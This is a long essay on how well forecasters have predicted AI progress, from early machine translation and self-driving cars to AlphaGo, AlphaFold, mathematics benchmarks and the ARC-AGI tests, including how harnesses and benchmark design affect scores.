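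Other researchers found that they had misjudged which problems were harder. In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it was comparatively easy to make computers perform like adults on intelligence tests, and difficult or impossible to give them the perception and movement of a one-year-old. This is now known as Moravec's paradox. He explained that animals' senses and movement have been evolving for hundreds of millions of years, and abstract reasoning for very little time. People find seeing and walking effortless because most of the processing is unconscious, so they omit or underestimate it when they list the parts of intelligence.

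Dreyfus warned in 1965 that pattern recognition, unlike the other branches of AI he reviewed, had never had a quick early success. He quoted two researchers in that area who suspected that progress in problem solving would remain a set of "isolated technical triumphs" until programs could perceive patterns.

It took nearly fifty years for programs to interpret sentences like the one about the councillors correctly. The computer scientist Hector Levesque turned such sentences into a test in 2011 and named it after Winograd. The best entry in a 2016 contest got 58% of a similar set of questions right, when guessing would have scored a little under half. By 2019, a neural network trained on large amounts of text scored about 90% on the original test. As with translation, the solution didn't come from extending the early program. Physical skill is taking even longer, and Patel wrote about robotics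 as an unsolved problem in December 2025.

The simplified worlds show that parts can be hard to join and that a method can depend on the problem being small. Moravec's paradox has a different cause, which is that the target stayed the same but people had described it by what they themselves find difficult.

### Self-driving cars

In 1995, two researchers from Carnegie Mellon University crossed the United States in a car that steered itself for 98% of the way, while they worked the pedals. Nine years later, driving without human help still looked a long way off. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, offered a million dollars to the team whose vehicle could finish a 142-mile course through the Mojave Desert on its own, and the best one travelled a little over seven miles.

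DARPA held the race again in October 2005, on a 132-mile course. Five vehicles finished, and Stanford University's vehicle won in just under seven hours. All but one of the 23 finalists went further than the best vehicle of the year before. In 2007, six teams completed a course through a mock town with other traffic. Google hired several of the leading engineers, and by August 2012 its cars had driven 300,000 miles on public roads, with a person ready to take over.

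Forecasts for self-driving cars shortened accordingly. Google co-founder Sergey Brin said in 2012 that ordinary people would be able to use them within five years. Elon Musk promised in 2016 that a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017, and in 2019 that more than a million Teslas could serve as driverless taxis in 2020. General Motors planned to launch a driverless taxi service in big cities in 2019.

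What remained was mostly a long list of unusual situations. One Google car came upon a woman in an electric wheelchair who was chasing a duck around the road. No single event of this kind matters much, but there are a great many kinds. Suppose that there are a thousand, and that each turns up once in ten million miles on average. A car then meets one every 10,000 miles, which is far too often if it can't cope. The chance of having met a given kind after m miles is

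1 − e^(−m / 10,000,000)

so in 300,000 miles Google's cars would have met only about thirty of the thousand. To see half of them, they would have had to drive seven million miles, and to see 99%, forty-six million. As engineers fix the common failures, each remaining one takes longer to find and removes a smaller share of the danger.

Some failures came from how the parts worked together. In March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. American accident investigators found that the car had detected her more than five seconds before the impact. It then kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else, and each time it ignored her earlier movements when predicting her path. Its designers also hadn't planned for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. In October 2023, a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary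 of General Motors, hit a woman in San Francisco whom another driver had knocked into its path. It stopped, then tried to pull over, which is normally sensible after a collision, and dragged her about twenty feet. General Motors stopped funding the taxi service the following year.

Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, opened a fully driverless service to the public in part of the Phoenix area in October 2020. In February 2026, it reported more than 400,000 rides a week in six American metropolitan areas. It also reported that over 127 million driverless miles, its cars had about 90% fewer crashes causing serious injury than human drivers would have had on the same roads. An earlier comparison by its researchers, published in a scientific journal, found an 85% reduction over 56.7 million miles. Both comparisons are the company's own, but the gap is large. They don't yet show much about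 deaths, because at the American average of a little over one death per hundred million miles, human drivers would have had only one or two in 127 million miles.

Fifteen years passed between the desert race and a public service. Brin's forecast was about three years too early if a service in one suburb is enough, and about eight years too early if it has to reach several large cities. Building a car that can drive anywhere a person can, in any weather, is harder still. Waymo's cars work in areas the company has mapped in advance, and remote staff respond when a car requests help. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, many of the cars stopped at dark traffic lights because so many were requesting confirmation at once. Engineers could hardly have found this fault with a handful of test cars, since it appears only when a large fleet needs help at the same time.

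Self-driving is mainly an example of later failures staying hidden until engineers fix the earlier ones. A car that leaves the road after seven miles doesn't get far enough to encounter something as unusual as the woman with the duck. The engineers also started in easier conditions, in a desert without pedestrians or oncoming traffic.

### The first step fallacy

Bar-Hillel called the general mistake "the fallacy of the first step". He thought that a machine that has gone from failing at a task to doing it badly has usually covered much less than half the distance to doing it well. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus extended this argument to AI as a whole. He reviewed game playing, problem solving, translation and pattern recognition, and found that dramatic early success was followed by unexpected difficulty in each, with translation as the model case. Some AI researchers had defined progress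 as movement towards the ultimate goal. Dreyfus objected that, by this definition, the first man to climb a tree could claim progress towards flying to the moon.

Bar-Hillel's remark is about how far away the goal is, while the man climbing a tree to reach the moon is on the wrong path. If distance is the only problem, more of the same work will eventually reach the goal, though it may take many times longer than expected. The climber's measured progress is real, but he will never reach the moon by climbing. Dreyfus thought AI was in the same position. He argued that people solve problems partly by noticing what matters without first examining every possibility, while digital computers could only go through the possibilities one by one. Early programs succeeded on tasks where that was enough.

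The two versions of the fallacy should change a forecast differently. Imagine someone in 1954 who gives the Georgetown method an 80% chance of extending to general translation, in five years, and a 20% chance of failing, in which case a new method will take sixty. Her expected wait is

0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 60 = 16 years

although five years is still both the most likely wait and the median. Anyone who asks only how long the method will take to finish the job is assuming that it can, and here this assumption hides two thirds of the expected wait. If the concern is only distance, she should lengthen the five years. If it is the path, she should also lower the 80%, and evidence of faster progress with the same method won't raise it again unless it comes from sentences of the difficult kind.

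Progress on the easy cases is therefore weak evidence for either claim. The Wright brothers' first flight at Kitty Hawk lasted twelve seconds and was a step toward the airliner, but a spectator judging by height alone would have thought the tree climber had made more progress.

### Papert's reply

Seymour Papert, a mathematician and AI researcher at MIT, answered Dreyfus in an angry and often funny memo, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968). He first objected to Dreyfus's evidence that the field had stagnated. Dreyfus had taken most of his examples from an anthology of the field's earliest papers, so he naturally found early successes and nothing after them. Dreyfus had also written that no program could play even amateur chess, but he later lost to a chess program.

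Papert also thought that Dreyfus had misunderstood what the difficulties meant. Early experiments are meant to find obstacles, and once a field has found them, it can divide the work among specialists. The first aircraft builders made and flew whole aeroplanes, while the people who later solved the problems of supersonic flight often couldn't have built one. Specialised work of this kind looks like a standstill to an outsider who judges each project by how much intelligence it produces. On this view, a longer list of known problems can be a sign of progress, because the problems existed before anyone listed them.

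Papert then asked what kind of barrier the researchers had met. Some barriers are absolute, since there are things no finite machine can do. Others come from missing theory, lack of money, or a shortage of people with the right skills. Dreyfus had inferred something close to an absolute barrier from small projects, each of which had taken less programming than a new computer language. Papert thought that a truly intelligent system would have to be large, so the failure of small ones proved little. He also pointed out that Dreyfus never asked what a computer with a thousand or a million times the capacity might do. His example of something out of reach for lack of money was a memory of a billion bits, about a thousandth of what an ordinary phone now holds.

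One of the smaller disputes between Dreyfus and Papert shows why the type of barrier matters. In 1957, a translation researcher promised a machine that could read a printed page within about two years, and Bar-Hillel later reported estimates of five years. Dreyfus wrote in 1965 that such machines were receding over the horizon. By 1968, according to Papert, several dozen kinds were for sale. He considered the principle straightforward and said the main difficulty had been making a machine read more cheaply than a typist. Falling computer prices were solving that problem without any new idea. The machines were still far from reading every kind of page, but the delay that Dreyfus had seen as a sign of a deeper problem was mostly due to cost.

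### After the targets were reached

Bar-Hillel described fully automatic translation of high quality as "altogether" unattainable. If he meant that no machine could ever do it, he was wrong. He had claimed that "no existing or imaginable program" could work out the meaning of "pen", and programs now do. Dreyfus predicted that significant progress in the harder areas would have to wait for an entirely different sort of computer, but today's language models run on digital machines. Both men inferred too much from the failure of the methods they knew. A review of Dreyfus's later book in The New York Review of Books had already pointed out the gap in his argument. He listed abilities that machines lacked, such as telling the essential from the inessential, but solving a complex problem largely consists of doing that, so saying that machines can't do it repeats that they can't solve the problem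 without explaining why.

The argument has held up much better as a claim about particular methods. The six rules of 1954 did not develop into a successful method, and statistics and then neural networks replaced hand-written grammar. Later conversational programs share almost nothing with SHRDLU. Someone who predicted in 1970 that the blocks-world approach would not scale up to ordinary English was right, although other methods eventually did.

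Driving is a more mixed case. The self-driving cars of 2005 already used laser scanners, maps and some machine learning, and Waymo grew directly out of the Stanford team's work. Engineers replaced many components, especially in vision, but they never had to start again. The early approach was sound, and the forecasts failed because more work remained than forecasters expected.

Papert was also only partly right. He was right that the small machines of the 1960s were poor evidence about large ones. But he expected intelligence to come from a lot of explicit knowledge and well-understood operations on it, and he dismissed those who hoped it would emerge from self-organising machines as romantics. Neural networks that learn from text are closer to what the romantics had in mind. Researchers would therefore have needed a theory they lacked, as well as the money and staff he emphasised. None of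 the three men could reliably tell from the results of the 1960s which barrier they faced.

The most useful test would have been to try each method on material its makers hadn't chosen. The Georgetown group learned more from a few months of examining its old code than the public had from the demonstration. Early success on such material is better evidence that a method extends to new cases, but needing new rules for every new sentence is evidence that it doesn't. For driving, the equivalent test was to measure how many miles a car could go between interventions on roads new to it, and how quickly that number grew.

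These histories do not provide a reliable correction factor for new forecasts. Good translation took at least twelve times as long as Dostert's longer estimate, and driverless taxis took about two and a half times as long to reach several cities as Brin expected. Multiplying the next forecast by an average of such ratios would treat these as typical AI problems, when they are famous because they were late. The same selection effect that gives unsolved targets a history of growth makes these cases easy to find, while problems that caused no such disappointment, such as reading print, get less attention. The cases can show that each mechanism is real and how large its effect can be, but not how many AI problems behave this way.

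## Which AI problems proved smaller than experts expected?

Papert's example of machines that read print shows that a problem can be smaller than its critics think. The same was later true of Go, protein structure, Winograd's ambiguous sentences and competition mathematics. In each case, specialists had expected the solution to take longer or to require a kind of knowledge that it didn't use. These cases are famous because the solutions came early, so they can't show how common such surprises are. Forecasting contests are better evidence of that, because the organisers choose the questions before anyone knows the answers.

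### Go

Two Go players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and each tries to surround more territory than the other. Chess programs search a tree of possible moves and score the positions at the ends of the branches, largely by adding up the values of the pieces. *Go-bot, go* (Schaeffer, Müller and Kishimoto, 2014) explains why this method failed for Go. A player has more than 250 options per turn, compared with about 40 in chess, and a game lasts several times as long. Scoring a position is even harder, because the value of a stone depends on all the others. The best programs therefore skipped this scoring, played many random games from each position, and preferred the moves that won most often. That made them about as good as a very strong amateur.

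Rémi Coulom, who wrote a Go program, guessed in 2014 that a machine would beat a top professional on equal terms in "maybe ten years", though he said he didn't like making predictions. In October 2015, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0. Scientific American's *Computer Beats Go Champion for First Time* quotes another Go programmer, David Fotland, who called the leap "completely unexpected". In March 2016, AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, 4–1.

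AlphaGo used a neural network to score board positions, a task other programmers had given up on. The network learned from human games and from games AlphaGo played against itself, which were easy to produce and always had a clear winner.

Some people had expected machines to win at Go soon. Brundage's *AlphaGo and AI Progress*, written just before the match with Lee, points out that in 2011 Hiroshi Yamashita extended the trend in playing strength and predicted a win in 2015. Michael Bowling, who had built a leading poker program, said about a year before the match that it would take five years at most. Forecasts were less accurate at a celebration of Alan Turing's centenary, which the LessWrong post *June 2012* describes. A moderator asked a hall full of eminent computer scientists when machines would win at Go, and only one person chose less than ten years. Readers of the post replied that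 the question had been confusing and that Go programs had been gaining about one stone of handicap a year, which pointed to a win in about five years.

AlphaGo surprised experts partly because of how much effort DeepMind put into it. The company had 15 to 20 people on the project, far more than earlier Go programs had, and AlphaGo's largest version ran on 280 graphics processors and 1,920 ordinary processors. According to Brundage, the smallest version was only slightly stronger than existing programs, and extra hardware alone took AlphaGo from amateur to professional level. Coulom may have judged the difficulty of Go correctly for a programmer working alone.

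Go is therefore mainly evidence that the subtask was easier than people thought. Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, goes further in *From games to biology and beyond* (2026), writing that AlphaGo's victory showed that techniques were ready for real scientific problems. At the time, Brundage concluded only that researchers had found general ways to build narrow systems, and that this need not bring them much closer to a general system. AlphaGo was good evidence that networks could learn judgements that experts can't put into words. But it had easy practice and a clear result for every game, and much of the work AGI would have to do offers neither.

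### Protein structure

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and biologists wanted to predict the shape from the sequence. Since 1994, a contest called CASP has tested prediction methods every two years on proteins whose structures laboratories have worked out but not yet published. Its main score runs from 0 to 100 and is roughly the percentage of the structure predicted correctly. A random guess scores about 20, a prediction with the right overall shape about 70, and one with nearly all the details right above 90.

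After the 2018 contest, the biologist Mohammed AlQuraishi forecast that the best median score would reach 70 to 90 in 2022. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 scored 92.4 in 2020. In *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14* (2020), AlQuraishi recalls that he had not expected scores above 90 until the late 2020s, although he hadn't written that down at the time. Google DeepMind's announcement (2020) quotes the Nobel laureate Venki Ramakrishnan as saying the advance had come "decades before many people in the field would have predicted". A company chooses its own quotations, so AlQuraishi's dated forecast is better evidence of what specialists expected. By his account, the forecast was about right for the second-best group.

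Earlier methods summarised the sequences of related proteins, predicted the distances between parts of the chain, and then used a separate procedure to find a shape that fitted those distances. The predicted distances could contradict one another, so that no real shape matched them all. AlphaFold 2 replaced these stages with one network, trained as a whole to predict the final structure from the sequences. AlQuraishi says he might once have thought such accuracy impossible without simulating the physics of the molecule. A forecaster who had listed a physics simulation among the remaining parts could have removed it from the list even though no one had built one.

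The organisers of CASP reported that AlphaFold scored above 90 on about two thirds of the targets. These were single proteins, and predicting how groups of proteins fit together remained to be done. AlQuraishi puts the field at "90% of the problem but 10% of the effort". This resembles Bar-Hillel's 80% fallacy, except that AlQuraishi openly states how much effort remains and still calls the core problem solved. He does so because experts now know roughly how to approach most of the rest, whereas before AlphaFold 2 they didn't know whether a solution was possible. He excludes the problem of working out the process by which a protein folds, which he thinks may take five, ten or a hundred years.

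AlphaFold 2 greatly improved the prediction of protein structures but added only a little to the understanding of how proteins fold. It is weak evidence about AGI because the network was built for one task and learned from examples that biologists had spent decades collecting.

### Winograd's sentences

Levesque wanted his Winograd test to use sentences that a machine could interpret only with knowledge about the world. Changing a single word reverses the answer, so grammar and simple word counts give a program little help. He came close to claiming that passing the test would be enough to show common sense. The organisers of the 2016 contest offered $25,000 for a score of 90%, and a language model reached that level about three years later.

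No prominent dated forecast accompanied the test, so it is weak evidence of how wrong forecasters were on timing. It is better evidence of what people thought a solution would need. Many expected it to need a store of everyday facts and a way of reasoning with them, as Lenat did with Cyc. The successful model had learned to fill in missing words in ordinary text, and its developers had then trained it further on about 40,000 sentences like those in the test.

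Those sentences came from WinoGrande, a larger collection that Keisuke Sakaguchi and colleagues published in 2019. They had filtered out many examples that a model could solve from word associations alone. The best model scored 79% on the remaining examples, compared with 94% for people. The original test had therefore been easier than it looked, partly because some of its sentences contained these associations.

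Even so, this success is better evidence of how far away AGI is than AlphaFold's. Developers could adapt the same kind of model to translate, summarise and answer questions, so a forecaster who had listed these as separate problems had reason to shorten the list. The case for removing common sense was weaker, because the test turned out to measure less of it than Levesque had intended.

### Competition mathematics

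MATH is a benchmark of 12,500 problems from school mathematics competitions. In August 2021, when the best system solved 6.9% of them, the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt and his research group started a forecasting contest with prize money. The forecasters predicted 12.7% for June 2022 and a little over 50% for 2025. Steinhardt's *AI forecasting one year in* (2022) reports that the actual figure for June 2022 was 50.3%. Steinhardt had thought the forecast for 2025 surprisingly high, and at least one person had told his group that the dataset was pointless because the problems were so far beyond existing systems.

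Forecasters with a strong record also expected slower progress. Steinhardt had paid one such group, Samotsvety, about $2,500 for a forecast, and it gave only about a one in four chance of a score above 50.3% for 2026. The timing exaggerated the contest forecasters' error, though, because the record result came out on the day the contest's first year ended.

The result came from Minerva, a Google language model that works through problems step by step in ordinary language (Wu 2022, *Minerva*). It also solved about 30% of a set of undergraduate problems in physics, biology, chemistry and economics. Its developers didn't need separate programs for algebra and geometry, so a forecaster who had counted these as separate parts would have listed too many.

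Forecasters then overcorrected. For the next year, the median forecast on Metaculus' *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset* was 76.3%, but the result was 69.6%. By the end of 2024, the best score had reached 94.8%, according to the result of Barnett's (2021) question, *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset*.

AI's success at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students, was a bigger surprise. In 2022, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked 169 subject specialists and "superforecasters", people with excellent records at predicting world events, when AI would win an Olympiad gold medal, among other questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that the specialists gave an 8.6% chance to gold by 2025 and the superforecasters 2.3%. In July 2025,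 systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems, enough for gold.

By then, developers could also have a model attempt huge numbers of problems with known answers and reinforce the reasoning that led to correct answers, much as AlphaGo had learned from its wins. The method works best where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and much of programming. Olympiad solutions are proofs, which are harder to check than a final number, so the medals suggest that the training had begun to help with less easily checked work too.

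Scores rose quickly on harder problems too. FrontierMath is a collection of extremely difficult mathematics problems with answers a program can check. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the best score on it went from 2% to 40.7% in about a year.

Of these cases, mathematics gives the strongest reason to think human-level AI is closer, because the methods also work in other subjects. The evidence that they do is strongest for tasks with checkable answers and weakens as answers get harder to check.

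### An easier subtask or a nearer target

An early success proves that a subtask was easier than forecasters thought. How much nearer it brings AGI depends on what they had believed about the connection between the two. Suppose that in 2022 someone gives AI a 40% chance of winning Olympiad gold by 2030 and gives AGI a 6% chance by the same year. She is sure that an AGI would be able to win gold, and would do so. Once she learns that AI has won, Bayes' theorem raises her probability of AGI by 2030 to

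0.06 / 0.40 = 0.15

or 15%. The general formula is

P(AGI | gold) = P(gold | AGI) × P(AGI) / P(gold)

and since P(gold | AGI) can't exceed 1, news of the medal alone can't raise her probability by more than a factor of 1 / P(gold). An unsurprising success therefore can't bring AGI much nearer, while a very surprising one might.

But she also learns that the winning system isn't an AGI. Suppose she had thought that in half the cases where AGI arrives by 2030, the first system to win gold would already be one. Those cases are now ruled out, so her probability falls from 15% to about 8%, still above the original 6%. If she had thought so in 80% of the cases, it falls to 3.4%. So the medal should raise or lower her original estimate depending on that share. The early date complicates this, because it leaves more time for the remaining work than a medal in 2029 would have.

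People who treat a subtask as necessary but far from sufficient have a simpler update to make. One reader of Steinhardt's post, who implied that he was an assistant professor and couldn't win Olympiad gold himself, wrote that he would be extremely surprised if AI could replace him before it won gold. For him, AI's medal removed one obstacle to replacing him but didn't suggest that he would be replaced soon.

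### Do forecasters err in one direction?

On all four of the tournament's questions about AI benchmarks and contests, the results were higher or came earlier than most participants expected. On average, the specialists had given the actual results a probability of 24.6% and the superforecasters 9.7%. If the questions had been independent, the specialists' forecasts would have implied about a one in 500 chance of all four results occurring, and the superforecasters' about one in 32,000. But advances in language models drove all four results, so they are closer to one large surprise than to four.

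In Steinhardt's contest, scores on a broad test of knowledge and on a video task also rose faster than forecasters expected, but progress was slower than expected on recognising images altered to fool the system.

In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander compares AI researchers' forecasts from surveys in 2016 and 2022 for 32 milestones, such as writing a school essay or folding laundry. He judged that six milestones had arrived earlier than the 2016 group predicted and that six others, including laundry and the video game Angry Birds, were overdue when he wrote in 2023. For the 2022 group, he counted nine that arrived early and none that arrived late.

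That second count is weaker evidence against the researchers' forecasts than it looks, because the earliest median date in the 2022 survey was 2024, so by 2023 a milestone could be early but not late. It is stronger evidence that eight of the nine fell outside the researchers' 90% ranges. ChatGPT met five of the milestones three months after the survey closed, and the researchers had expected those to take between four and ten years. They had noticed the progress in mathematics, since they had moved their date for matching the top competitors in the Putnam, a university mathematics contest, from 2051 to 2027.

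More recent forecasts have done better. Epoch AI compared the predictions of 421 people, many of them early in AI careers, with the results at the end of 2025. Some answered before OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised several of the starting scores.

| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
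| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 55%, or 71.7% with o3 | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (computer security) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2%, or 24% with o3 | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

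The forecasters were close on RE-Bench and FrontierMath, but predicted too little progress on two other benchmarks and too much on one. They followed AI closely and were forecasting only one year ahead, which is easier than the four years in Steinhardt's contest. A later panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute still underestimated scores on LiveCodeBench Pro, a benchmark of competitive programming problems.

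*What AI can currently do is not the story* (Erdil, 2025) offers an explanation that fits much of this record. Erdil thinks extending a trend works fairly well for tasks AI can already do at some basic level, and badly for tasks it can't do at all, because scores often stay near zero and then climb quickly. He notes that a well-known 2016 list of what AI could do left out programming, mathematics and image generation. The MATH forecasters started from 6.9%, with hardly any trend to extend, while those who predicted FrontierMath after o3 started from 24%, when scores were already climbing. Cybench fits less well, since it started at 35% and forecasts were still much too low. Epoch AI found that many of the forecasters had reasoned that the tasks were hard instead of extending the trend.

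The evidence that people are too optimistic about broad real-world targets is weaker. Much of it consists of confident promises by founders and researchers, such as those about driverless cars, and people remember these promises because they failed. The 2022 tournament's forecasters did overestimate how quickly companies would cut the cost of green hydrogen and capture carbon dioxide from the air, but neither is an AI problem. In the 2025 survey, forecasters overestimated public concern but underestimated the companies' revenue by almost half, and revenue is surely a real-world result. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues, 2020) suggests that the important difference may be how precisely people define the target. In 1995, a standard AI textbook extrapolated from the ratings of chess programs and correctly predicted that one would overtake Garry Kasparov in 1997.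 No comparable rating exists for machine intelligence in general, and forecasts of it have been much less accurate.

Skill at predicting benchmarks doesn't settle when AGI will arrive either. Half of the people in the 2025 survey expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They predicted the year's results about as well as those who expected such machines later. Epoch AI explains that someone can expect scores to rise quickly and AGI to take decades if they think scores are a poor measure of how close AGI is.

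## What does a solved benchmark show about the ability it was built to measure?

The ARC-AGI benchmarks exist to track how far AI is from AGI. The AI researcher François Chollet created the first version in 2019, and the ARC Prize Foundation, which he co-founded, has since released two more. The foundation defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. AI systems have gone from failing most tasks to scoring high on all three versions, yet the foundation doesn't consider any of these systems an AGI.

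### Three versions of ARC-AGI

Each task in ARC-AGI-1 consists of a few pairs of coloured grids. A hidden rule turns the first grid of a pair into the second, and the test-taker must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. People take about 30 seconds on average. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's paper on the latest version, Chollet wanted to rule out the memorisation that had helped AI reach superhuman scores elsewhere. Every task therefore has its own rule and requires only basic notions such as objects and shapes.

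The winner of a 2020 contest solved about 20% of the ARC tasks by trying combinations of hand-written operations. Making language models bigger hardly raised scores. The breakthrough came in 2024, with systems that adapted or reasoned at length while working on a task. By February 2026 the best score was above 96%, as Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues report in *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026).

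Most of these tasks needed only one or two steps of reasoning, which made them vulnerable to brute-force search. For ARC-AGI-2, the foundation kept the grid format but made test-takers combine several rules in sequence or apply a rule differently depending on context. People need about five minutes per task.

ARC-AGI-3 consists of small video games. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid and has a few controls, but gets no instructions and has to find out what counts as winning. The foundation wanted to test whether a system could explore, learn how a game works, choose a goal and plan towards it.

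| Version | What the test-taker must do | Early best score | Later best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | Infer a rule from a few examples | about 20% (2020 contest) | over 96% (February 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-2 (March 2025) | Combine several rules | a few per cent (launch) | 84.6% (February 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3 (March 2026) | Learn a game without instructions | 0.50% (launch) | 62.7% (September 2026) |

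The percentages for the games don't mean the same as those for the grids. If a strong human player needs h moves to finish a level on first meeting it, and an AI system needs a moves, the system earns

(h / a)^2

for that level, with a cap slightly above 1. A system that takes 100 moves where the person took 10 earns 1%. Later levels count for more, and unfinished levels earn nothing.

Because of the squaring, a low score can make a system look less capable than it is. In a game with five levels, the first is worth one fifteenth of the total. A model that finished only the first level of every game, taking 3.7 times as many moves as the human, would score about 0.5%. The best model at launch got that score, but a model could also get it by matching the human on the first level of one game in thirteen and failing everything else.

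A score of 100% is also well above the ordinary human level. The foundation's report that humans can solve every game means that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it. OpenAI estimates from the testers' records that the average person would score 48% on the public games.

### Two scores for the same model

OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, it scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another. A harness is the software that passes a model each new observation and controls what the model can remember between moves.

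The standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how this affected an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. After each move, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning and kept only its moves and brief notes. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, it also dropped the oldest moves. When OpenAI staff let Sol keep its reasoning and summarise old material, its score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text.

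ARC Prize's second harness, the Provider Adapter, has both features. Astra scored 96.7% on this harness even when the testers set its reasoning effort to "none", compared with 62.7% at maximum effort on the standard harness.

The launch score of 0.50% came from the minimal interface, so progress since March is the rise from 0.50% to 62.7%. Comparing 0.50% with 99.9% would credit Astra with gains that the older models might also have made with a better memory. News outlets made this mistake when they compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8% on the standard harness. The Next Web acknowledges in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its own coverage did the same.

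Most of the improvement still seems to come from the model. Even when Sol could keep its reasoning, it scored only 38.3% on the public games, which are easier than the private games on which Astra scored 99.9%.

It is debatable which harness better measures the ability. The foundation believes that a future AGI should manage with the minimal interface. OpenAI replies that it trains its models to keep their reasoning and sells them that way. OpenAI's argument is reasonable, because the human testers could remember their reasoning between moves, and a person who couldn't would struggle too. The standard harness is more useful for following the trend, but the Provider Adapter better shows what users can get from Astra.

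In March, a forecaster estimating the work left might have read a score of 0.50% as proof that models couldn't explore or learn the rules of a new game, and added a large missing ability to her list. Some of that gap was only missing memory, which developers could supply by changing two settings.

How a harness presents the game may also matter. In *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (Banwait, 2026), Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro played the first level of one game. It failed after 200 to 300 moves when it received the screen as a table of numbers, but needed only 12 to 24 when it received a picture. This was a single trial, and the foundation had concluded that perception was not what held models back. It had seen Claude Opus 4.6's score on a variant of one game rise from 0% to 97.1% with a harness from Duke University, while the text format stayed the same. On another game, the model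 scored 0% even with that harness. The harness's designers had worked with only a few of the public games, so the foundation doesn't count such gains as progress towards AGI.

### Why a new test starts near zero

*ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the foundation's report on the previous year's contest, says that the foundation designs every version of its benchmark to be "easy for humans, hard for AI". This is a sensible way to find out what AI still lacks, but it makes low AI scores at launch almost inevitable.

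Suppose people can do 1,000 kinds of task and AI can do 900 of them. Designers build a test from the 100 it fails, and AI scores zero. A year later, developers have solved half of these tasks, so AI scores about 50%. The designers build a second test from the 50 remaining failures and, a year after that, a third from the 25 still left. AI scores zero on each test at launch, although the remaining work has shrunk from 100 tasks to 25. The launch scores would have been the same if developers had instead kept discovering new kinds of task and the list of failures had grown to 400.

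A test that sampled all 1,000 tasks at random would have given scores of 90%, 95% and 97.5%. Forecasters could also learn from how many of the designers' proposed tasks AI fails. If the designers proposed 200 tasks that people find easy and AI failed 20, that would suggest AI fails about 10% of such tasks that these designers can think of. The foundation tried 414 candidate games on people and used 135, but this ratio doesn't estimate AI's failure rate, because the foundation mainly checked whether people could finish the games and whether random play could win.

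Selection can also make a model's score rise without any improvement in the model, if the test's designers drop every question that the model answers correctly. Suppose a model gets each of 100 questions right half the time. The designers run it once and keep the 50 or so that it got wrong. On a second run, the model will answer about half of those correctly, so its score rises from zero to about 50%.

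Vahdati and colleagues instead conclude from the low scores on new versions that all current systems share a fundamental limit in combining rules. Every type of system in their survey scored two to three times lower on ARC-AGI-2 than on ARC-AGI-1. But the designers had aimed ARC-AGI-2 at weaknesses of the systems that did well on ARC-AGI-1, so a general drop was likely whether or not the limit was fundamental. The drop also shrank quickly. In the survey's figures, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 93.0% on ARC-AGI-1 and 68.8% on ARC-AGI-2, a drop of about a quarter. For Gemini 3 Deep Think, the drop was about an eighth.

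A new version of a benchmark should raise a forecaster's estimate of the remaining work only if it tests something she hadn't already counted, so a series of new versions doesn't prove that the target grew. ARC-AGI's designers announced ARC-AGI-2 in 2022, about two years before any system did well on ARC-AGI-1. Anyone who knew of the plan already had reason to expect more work after ARC-AGI-1.

The failures still matter despite this selection. By the foundation's definition, AGI hasn't arrived if there is even one kind of skill that people can acquire and AI can't. A low score at launch is therefore strong evidence that something is missing, although it is only weak evidence of how much is missing.

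How quickly scores rise afterwards is more informative. Systems took about five years to do well on ARC-AGI-1. The best score on ARC-AGI-2 rose from a few per cent to 84.6% in eleven months, and the best score on ARC-AGI-3 reached 62.7% in under six months. Part of this acceleration must come from the prize money and attention that the benchmarks now attract, so the acceleration overstates how much faster AI is acquiring abilities that nobody tests.

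### When developers train for the test

In March 2025, ARC Prize (2025) praised ARC-AGI-1 as the only benchmark to have shown exactly when AI moved beyond pure memorisation. A year later, the foundation believed that the leading models were using a subtler shortcut than memorisation on both ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2. Developers can have a model generate millions of similar puzzles and then train it on the reasoning that solves them, as they do with mathematics problems. Most puzzles in the real test then resemble ones from its training.

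The foundation's evidence comes from Gemini 3 Deep Think's reasoning on ARC-AGI-2. The testers gave the model grids of numbers and didn't mention the benchmark or any colours, but the model referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, the colours ARC-AGI uses for those numbers. It had evidently seen a good deal of ARC-AGI material, although this doesn't show whether anyone had trained it for the test on purpose.

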